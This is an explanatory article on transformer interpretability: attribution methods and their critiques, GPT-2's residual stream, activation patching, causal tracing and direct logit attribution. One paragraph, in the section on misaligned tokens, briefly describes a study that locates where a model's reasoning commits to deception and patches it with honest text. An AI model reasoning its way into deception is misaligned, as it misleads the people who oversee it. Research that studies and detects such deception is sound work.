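# Why Discrete Tokens and the Residual Stream Made the Components of Transformers Easier to Interpret

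## What is inside a transformer that input attribution does not show?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of items through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, including those in ChatGPT and Claude. These models receive text as tokens, usually words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and output a probability for every token that could come next. Developers specify the layers and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, without anyone choosing what each one represents. Interpretability is the study of what these networks have learned and how they produce their outputs.

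Before about 2020, most attempts to explain a particular decision of a network scored parts of its input by their influence on that decision, which is called input attribution. For example, a researcher would take a photograph that the network had labelled "dog" and colour the pixels that most influenced the label. With transformer language models, researchers turned to working out what each part inside the network does, though some had already examined single neurons in older language networks and circuits of neurons in image networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research on transformers, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the research is feasible partly because a transformer consists of separate modules and its layers add their results together.

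### Scoring the input

The simplest attribution method for neural networks is gradient saliency. An image classifier computes a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$ from an image $I$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the case where this score is a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance directly. A deep network has no fixed weight per pixel, because its score is a highly non-linear function of the image. Close to one given image $I_0$, however, a weighted sum approximates that function, and the weights of the sum are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

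$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel (for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the colour channels). One backward pass through the network computes the saliency of every pixel. A small change to a pixel with high saliency changes the class score a lot.

Such maps do contain information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained only on class labels. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training data included object positions.

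The gradient describes the function at a single point, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line between them:

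$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the rest, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

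Integrated gradients takes the difference between the network's output on the image and its output on the baseline, and divides it among the pixels. Gradient saliency instead measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The scores from integrated gradients depend on the choice of baseline, because a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it.

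### Testing whether the maps depend on the network

Attribution maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels a network uses. A map that highlights the dog in a photo looks right, but the network may have relied on the grass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a weaker requirement, that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when somebody destroys that learning.

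"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, with random ones in 17 steps, working block by block from the output down until the whole network was random. After each step, it recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals, using rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores) and two measures of visual similarity. It repeated the procedure on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

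Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and those of Grad-CAM, a method that makes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer. The maps of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change however much of the network was random. Neither did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. For an Inception v4 network that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray, Guided Backpropagation gave practically the same picture with trained weights as with entirely random ones.

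With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird in a test photograph remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But when the signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on their training images by memorising them, and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit's strokes. An edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model, produced pictures very similar to some of the maps. People may have found those maps convincing because edges usually coincide with objects.

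Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who helped invent integrated gradients, disputed part of this in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of the test. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero under any network, so any two maps agree on them. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the scores, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the random network fell to 0.0. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the image by random numbers. They concluded only that this test had not shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy.

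Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Pure noise scores very well on it, because two unrelated noise maps do not resemble each other, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. In a different test, which blurs patches of an image and compares the effect on the prediction with the map, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient. Binder and colleagues also randomised single layers of ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The class scores before and after randomisation still correlated strongly, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

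These objections weaken the case against integrated gradients and show that passing the test means little. Guided Backpropagation is still unsuitable for finding out what training did, because its maps hardly differ between a trained network and one whose weights are all random.

### What the scores leave open

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) identified a problem that better maps would not solve. They studied methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means, roughly, that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method from cooperative game theory. They proved that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, inferring a model's behaviour from such scores can work no better than guessing at random.

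Suppose two models each take a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first computes $f(x) = x$. The second, $g$, rises from 0 with slope 3 to a height of 2 at $x = 2/3$, then falls with slope −3 to a height of 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the input's score to be 1 in both models. Yet increasing the input slightly raises $f$ and lowers $g$, so we can't infer from a positive score that more of the input would raise the output.

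The theorem shows what can happen, and Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, where the methods often came close to random guessing. They advise defining the practical question first and then running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs, which often answers the question more reliably than a general-purpose score.

Attribution still answers narrower questions. The 2022 preprint of the same work, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, includes a proposition that the plain gradient correctly gives the direction in which the output moves when the input changes very slightly. For the two models above, the gradients are 1 and −3, and both are correct. Integrated gradients is also correct by its own definition, which divides the difference in output between a baseline and the input among the features, along a straight line from one to the other. Users go wrong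 when they treat either result as the answer to a different question, such as whether a model relies on a spurious cue.

Input attribution methods remain in wide use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches both gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, and describes a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at". Theorists still debate the foundations of these methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a version for the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging over many models helps, but it no longer orders the features within a correlated group.

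Attribution is harder in language models because a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Attribution methods therefore work on the vector that the model looks up for each token, then combine the scores of the vector's entries into one score per token. Integrated gradients can use a vector of zeros as its baseline, but the points on the line from that baseline to a token's vector generally don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary.

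As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues describe attribution methods as scalable and widely used for debugging, for both tokens and pixels, but note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They judge the methods suitable for triage and a first audit of a model, but insufficient on their own to explain its internal computation. Researchers also apply the same gradient calculations to values inside the network, using the scores as a guide to which parts to examine more closely.

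Input scores also cannot describe a mechanism for a more basic reason, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a strength. One of their axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the scores must therefore ignore every aspect of how a network is built, including its architecture. For example, if one network adds $a$ and $b$ and squares the sum, while another computes $a^2$, $2ab$ and $b^2$ separately and adds them, integrated gradients gives both the same scores by design. This is reasonable for a bank customer who wants to know which details lowered a credit rating, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the network adds or squares first.

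The difference can matter in practice because tests cover only some inputs. Two models may give the same outputs on a whole test set while one uses a sound rule and the other uses a shortcut that fails on other inputs.

### One token's way through GPT-2 small

We can see what an attribution score leaves out by following one token through a real model. GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and researchers often study it. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each position in the text by a vector of 768 numbers. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, which makes 144 heads in all. The model is decoder-only, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. We will follow the last token of the text "the election of Barack".

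The first step is the embedding. The model looks up the vector for the token $x_t$ in a table $W_E$ and adds a vector $p_t$ for the position:

$$h_0^t = W_E[x_t] + p_t$$

The table has one row of 768 numbers for each token, about 38.6 million numbers in total. The vector $h_0^t$ is the initial state of the residual stream, the vector at this position to which every later layer adds its output.

Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step rescales it. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

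$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Only the copy that goes into the layer changes. The stream itself stays as it was.

Next come the 12 attention heads of the first layer. Write $u_s = N(h_{\ell-1}^s)$ for the normalized stream at position $s$. Each head turns these vectors into queries $q_s = W_Q u_s$, keys $k_s = W_K u_s$ and values $v_s = W_V u_s$, which have 64 entries each. The head then computes a weight for every position $s$ up to $t$:

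$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{64}\right)}$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1. A position gets a large weight when its key matches the query at "Barack". The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the average back into 768 numbers:

$$a^t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

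If a head puts most of its weight on "election", then what it adds at "Barack" depends mainly on the stream at "election". Attention is the only step in which information passes from one position to another. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream (leaving out constant terms):

$$h'^{\,t}_\ell = h_{\ell-1}^t + \sum_{j=1}^{12} a_{\ell,j}^t$$

For speed, most software instead stacks the results of the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the two calculations are equivalent. The output of a single head is therefore well defined, even where the program never computes it separately.

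The MLP layer comes after attention and processes each position separately:

$$h_\ell^t = h'^{\,t}_\ell + W_2\, g\!\left(W_1 N(h'^{\,t}_\ell) + b_1\right) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ produces 3,072 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. The function $g$ is a smooth variant of ReLU that lets large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero. Each neuron has its own column of 768 numbers in $W_2$, and the layer adds that column to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activity. The whole model has 36,864 such neurons.

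After 12 rounds of attention and MLP, the model normalizes the stream a last time and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$z^t = W_U\, N(h_{12}^t), \qquad P(\text{next token} = v) = \frac{\exp(z_v^t)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w^t)}$$

The vector $z^t$ has 50,257 entries, called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", the logit for "Obama" will be among the highest after "Barack". GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers for $W_E$ and $W_U$, while many other models learn two separate ones.

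Every layer only adds to the stream, so the stream's final state at "Barack" is a sum of 157 vectors: the embedding with its position, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLP layers. Integrated gradients could give "election" a high score for the prediction of "Obama". That score would be the same whether one head in the second layer or twenty heads together moved the information from "election" to "Barack", as long as the model's outputs were the same for every input.

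### Claims about components

Component-level interpretability tries to explain what a component, such as an attention head, a neuron or an MLP layer, computes, and tests the explanation by changing that component. A claim about a component should specify what it responds to and what it then adds to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues set a similar standard for the wider field of mechanistic interpretability, requiring an analysis to examine the model's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

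For example, a researcher might propose that a certain head copies names from earlier in the text so that the model can repeat them. If so, removing the head should lower the logit of the earlier name and hardly change the model's predictions on texts without names. The researcher can test this by ablation, which means setting the head's output to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. The average is often better, because later layers may never receive a zero output from the head in normal operation.

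Another test is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a second text with a different name, records the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the first text. The prediction should shift towards the name in the second text. If it doesn't, the proposal is doubtful, however plausible the head looked on inspection.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the insistence on intervention to the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions, which made researchers wary of conclusions from observation alone. The paper also describes a weakness of ablation. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect and removing both has a large one, so testing heads one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. Later layers may also compensate for a missing component, and a correct account of one component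 may still omit others that contribute to the same behaviour.

Researchers turned to studying the components of transformers over about three years. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages between February and November 2019, so outsiders could inspect and alter the model. In August 2020, a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's output matrix to the intermediate states of the residual stream. On December 22, 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published their framework for transformer circuits, which treats each attention head as a separate part with its own function.

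Researchers often credit four properties of the architecture with making such work easier. The vocabulary is finite, so every input and every possible output is an item on a known list. The residual stream is additive, so each component's contribution remains a separate term in a sum. Attention heads move information between positions, and their attention weights show which positions it came from. Finally, the residual stream after every layer is a vector of 768 numbers, the form the unembedding matrix accepts, so a researcher can apply the matrix halfway through the model and get a list of tokens.

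## What does a finite vocabulary of tokens make possible?

Every token comes from a known list, so a researcher can replace "France" with "Japan" in a sentence. The result is another ordinary sentence, and anyone can read what changed. A pixel is a brightness or colour value, and altering one rarely changes what a photograph shows. To turn a photograph of the Colosseum into one of the Eiffel Tower, the researcher would have to replace nearly every pixel, including the sky and the passers-by, and the network's response might depend on any of those changes. A fixed list of tokens also lets researchers write out the weights of an attention head as a table from tokens to tokens.

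Tokens also make it possible to identify a vector in the residual stream by its layer and token position. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a viewer for these vectors, arranges them in a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. For Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, a prompt of 20 tokens fills 680 cells above the row of embeddings. Each column has a readable piece of text at the bottom. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens as the layers progress, so the cell above "France" may hold much more than the word.

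In text, a researcher can measure what happens inside a model at the last token of a person's name and average the measurements over a thousand sentences. The layers of an image network also have positions, but the same position, such as the top left corner, can show different things in different photographs.

### Minimal pairs and the logit difference

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one respect, ideally in a single token, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". Since no position can use information from later ones, the vectors for "The capital of" are the same in both runs, and the first difference appears at the country's name. Whatever makes the model answer "Paris" in one run and "Tokyo" in the other must start at the country's position and reach the last token through attention.

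To measure the effect, researchers usually subtract the logit of one answer from that of the other:

$$\mathrm{LD} = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Tokyo}} = \ln\frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Tokyo})}$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. A logit difference of 3 means that "Paris" is about 20 times as probable as "Tokyo", whatever the logits of the other tokens are. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends this measure because components that raise both logits equally don't affect it. For example, a head that makes all city names more likely is useful to the model, but it doesn't help the model choose between Paris and Tokyo.

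### Activation patching, step by step

A minimal pair shows that a token matters. Activation patching uses the pair to find out where in the model the difference matters, with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of France is", and the researcher saves its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The capital of Japan is", and the researcher records the logit difference.
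3. In the patched run, the model processes the prompt about Japan again, but the researcher overwrites one value, such as the output of one head, with the saved value from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there.

The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

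As a made-up example, suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. Then $R = (2.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75$, so the patch restores 75% of the effect. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 for "Tokyo" in the corrupted run and about 7.4 to 1 for "Paris" in the patched run, although the prompt still asks about Japan.

The researcher repeats the third run for every head, or for every cell of the grid, and compares the results. The shares needn't add up to 100%. If the same information passes through the country's column in layer 3 and again in layer 4, patching either cell may restore almost the whole effect. A share is negative when the inserted value pushes the answer further from the clean one.

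*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several names for this technique and its close relatives: interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

Zahedi and colleagues recently gave Gemma a series of questions and answers about capitals, ending with "Russia", and replaced the cell at "Russia" with the corresponding cell from a prompt about Japan. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it still answered "Moscow", because later tokens had already received the information needed for the answer. Across four tasks, including antonyms and English–French translation, copying one word's cell into another prompt produced the copied word's answer for 80% to 99% of the items.

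### Tracing gender bias with swapped words

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used swapped words to locate gender bias in GPT-2. Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where it separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug can affect patients directly, but also indirectly if its side effects lead them to take aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated heads and neurons as the intermediate variables.

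In one example, Vig and colleagues used the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". The logarithm of this ratio is a logit difference. With "nurse", the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", they were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had with "man".

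The experiment used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer, then changed "she" to "he". They intervened on a head by replacing its attention weights. Changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5.

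These measurements depend on training, unlike the maps of Guided Backpropagation. On the profession prompts, swapping the word had an average effect of 112 in trained GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights. An effect of 0 means the ratio did not change.

However, changing neurons one at a time would have understated their joint effect. The separate effects of all the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when Vig and colleagues changed them together. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3%.

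### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching concerns factual knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements that it completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", rather than by swapping tokens. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings, and on average it lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The paper then restored one vector at a time from the clean run, a procedure called causal tracing.

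Restoring a vector near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, brought the answer back, as expected so close to the output. More surprisingly, restoring a vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, also helped recover the answer. This effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single vector recovered 8.7 percentage points of probability, almost half of what the noise had removed.

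Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, in runs of ten layers because restoring a single layer usually had a negligible effect. At the last subject token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention layers 1.6. The researchers proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

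Sometimes the decisive token comes before the last token of the subject. The decisive cells were above "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", and above "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player". Such exceptions are easy to notice because every column is labeled with a word. Meng and colleagues also computed integrated gradients for the internal vectors of the same examples. These maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers.

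As a further test, Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, which the researchers took as support for the location that causal tracing had found.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, disputed that inference. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. They measured the tracing effect and the success of an edit at several layers for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit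 success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

A ceiling effect could explain part of this result. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average across these combinations, the layer alone explained only 58.5% of the variance, which left room for tracing to improve the prediction, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

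They thought causal tracing identifies where a representation carries information during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override that information, so they did not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. An edit can succeed at a layer that plays no special part in recalling the fact, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the model recalls the fact there.

The later paper *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) supports a narrower link between locating a fact in a model and editing it. It compared several ways of choosing which parts to edit. Edits to the parts where the model first looks up a fact held up better than others when the question came in a different format or when someone retrained the model on the old facts. So a location can be useful for editing, but identifying a useful one requires knowing what happens there, which a high patching score doesn't show.

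### Swapping tokens or adding noise

Causal tracing adds noise to token embeddings. Like the intermediate points in integrated gradients, a noisy embedding almost never matches any token, so the first layer receives an input that never occurred in training. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" avoids this problem because both sentences are normal English.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapped tokens by building 145 matched pairs of factual prompts and repeating the experiment on the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. With noise, they found the clear peak near layer 16 that Meng and colleagues had reported, but with swapped tokens the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

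Restoring several layers at once also made the peak more pronounced. With noise, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Several MLP layers may jointly do something that none does alone, in which case the result applies to the window as a whole.

A second experiment suggests why adding noise and swapping tokens give different results. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Near the end of the network, a few heads attend to the correct name and copy it. On unaltered prompts, these heads put 58% of their attention on "Mary". Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads work the same way with the names exchanged. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and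 21% on the other.

The difference also appears in patching. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide the copying recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a fraction of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one early head look harmful, though other evidence indicates that the head helps. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism Zhang and Nanda wanted to locate, as well as removing the information about who gave the book.

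They therefore recommend swapping tokens instead of adding noise wherever possible. They don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J the swaps gave the sharper peak. They also call their evidence for the explanation tentative. Even so, the comparison is the most direct evidence that discreteness is useful for this kind of experiment. The vocabulary provides alternative inputs that the model can process normally, and a swapped prompt, unlike a noisy one, has a definite second answer.

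The results also depend on whether effects are measured by probability or by logit difference. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely. After a swap, the correct name's average probability was only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most that much on average, and measuring by probability revealed only one of these heads. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both. In the factual prompts with swapped tokens, effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

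### When the tokens don't line up

The main practical drawback is that tokens are not words, so what a component learns can depend on how the developers happened to divide up the text. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when it follows a space, as in the middle of a sentence, but splits into "R" and "alph" when it doesn't, as after an opening quotation mark. In small models, they found attention heads that partly specialise in handling such splits. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

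Split words make patching harder because the two prompts need matching positions. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*, a tool that lets people patch a model by dragging one cell onto another. If the replacement takes two, every later word moves two positions earlier, and the cell at position 9 no longer belongs to the same word in both runs.

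Researchers usually discard examples that the tokenizer splits in unsuitable ways. Vig and colleagues left out every profession that GPT-2 splits, and Zahedi and colleagues used only words that are single tokens. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how models draw conclusions from the names of drugs, compared real names with variants containing invented parts. It kept only sets in which all four versions of a prompt had the same number of tokens and the real and fully altered names differed measurably, which left 168 sets. The pattern was very similar in a second model, but the filtering favours names that the tokenizer divides alike. Similarly, methods that read intermediate states as words can name only concepts that have their own token.

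In prompts about choices over time, the phrases for delays and rewards vary in length. To patch between such prompts, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used fixed markers in the prompt template as anchors and matched the positions between those markers by interpolation. This keeps a patch within the corresponding part of the prompt, though it may pair tokens with different roles.

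*The Point of No Return* (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model's written reasoning commits to deception. It replaced the internal values over that whole sentence with values from an honest continuation, and added further honest sentences when the first was too short. The first token replaced the first, the second replaced the second, and so on, whatever the words were. To choose which heads to patch, it used an approximation called attribution patching:

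$$\Delta m \approx \sum_j \left(z_j^{H} - z_j^{D}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j^{D}}$$

Here $m$ is the measured outcome, and $z_j^{D}$ and $z_j^{H}$ are a head's values at token $j$ in the deceptive and the honest text. The gradient is used to estimate the effect of patching each head without a separate run for every one. This is similar to gradient saliency, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference in the head's values between two actual runs.

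Answers of several tokens need different scoring, because comparing first-token logits can't distinguish two numbers that start with the same token. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about bar charts, sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and subtracts one total from the other. For single-token answers, this equals the logit difference. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) avoids the problem by listing the permitted answers in the prompt. For example, after "Rome is the capital of", the model must respond with one of five countries or "unknown".

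Patching can also be done without words, as the chart study shows. The researchers replaced the vectors that represent a region of one chart with those from a matching chart that had a different correct answer. But someone has to construct such a pair of images, whereas a vocabulary already contains thousands of substitutes for a word.

Good comparisons are still difficult to design with words. Before building their tool, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students on reading intermediate states. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but the students struggled to turn single examples into experiments that could support a general claim.

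The result also depends on which token the researcher swaps. Zhang and Nanda first changed only the second "John" in the sentence about John and Mary and, measuring by logit difference, detected one of the three main heads that copy the answer. When they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, almost every variant of the method found all three. The two swaps trace different information through the same heads, because the second "John" determines which name is correct, while the earlier names supply the options. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several swaps before concluding that a component has no part in a task.

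## What follows from layers adding to the residual stream?

Activation patching takes a separate run of the model for every component. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can get part of the same information from a single run. Written as a formula, the sum of 157 vectors in GPT-2 small is (leaving out constant terms):

$$h_{12} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12} a_{\ell,j} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} m_\ell$$

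Here $e$ is the embedding with its position, $a_{\ell,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The step from this vector to the logits is almost linear, so the logits are also a sum with one term per component.

### Direct logit attribution

Suppose we want to know which components made the model prefer "Paris" to "Tokyo". Let $u_{\text{Paris}}$ and $u_{\text{Tokyo}}$ be their rows in the unembedding matrix. Without the final normalization, the logit difference would be the dot product of $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Tokyo}}$ with $h_{12}$. Since $h_{12}$ is a sum, we can take the dot product with each term separately and add the results. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego et al., 2023) splits a logit into its parts this way.

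Most of the normalization step fits into this scheme. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned scale $\gamma$ are both linear, and the learned shift $\beta$ only adds a constant. The exception is the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which depends on the whole stream. Researchers hold $\sigma$ at the value it had in the run, so that it becomes a common divisor:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{157} w\cdot \bar c_i + \text{constant}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{Tokyo}})$$

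The vectors $\bar c_i$ are the 157 terms of the first sum, each with its own mean subtracted. Computing the separate terms is called direct logit attribution. These terms add up exactly for the run being analyzed, but using them to predict the effect of removing a component requires a further assumption, because removing it would also change $\sigma$.

As a made-up example, take a tiny model with only four contributions to the logit difference. The embedding contributes 0.2, one attention head 1.9, a second head −0.6 and an MLP layer 0.5:

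$$0.2 + 1.9 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0$$

Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$, the model assigns "Paris" about 7.4 times the probability of "Tokyo". The first head accounts for most of the difference, and the second reduces it.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with a sentence for the model to label. The summed contributions matched the model's logit difference with an average error of 0.045. On prompts with twelve examples, the average logit difference in favour of the correct label was 0.68. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed 0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11.

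In these figures, the credit goes to whichever component wrote to the stream last. Gao and Gao also used activation patching, with pairs of prompts in which one example sentence belonged to a different class. Patching just twenty heads from layers 21 to 29 reproduced about 60% of the resulting change in the answer. Those heads collect the information about the labels, but direct logit attribution alone would have made them look minor because later attention and MLP layers turn much of that information into logits.

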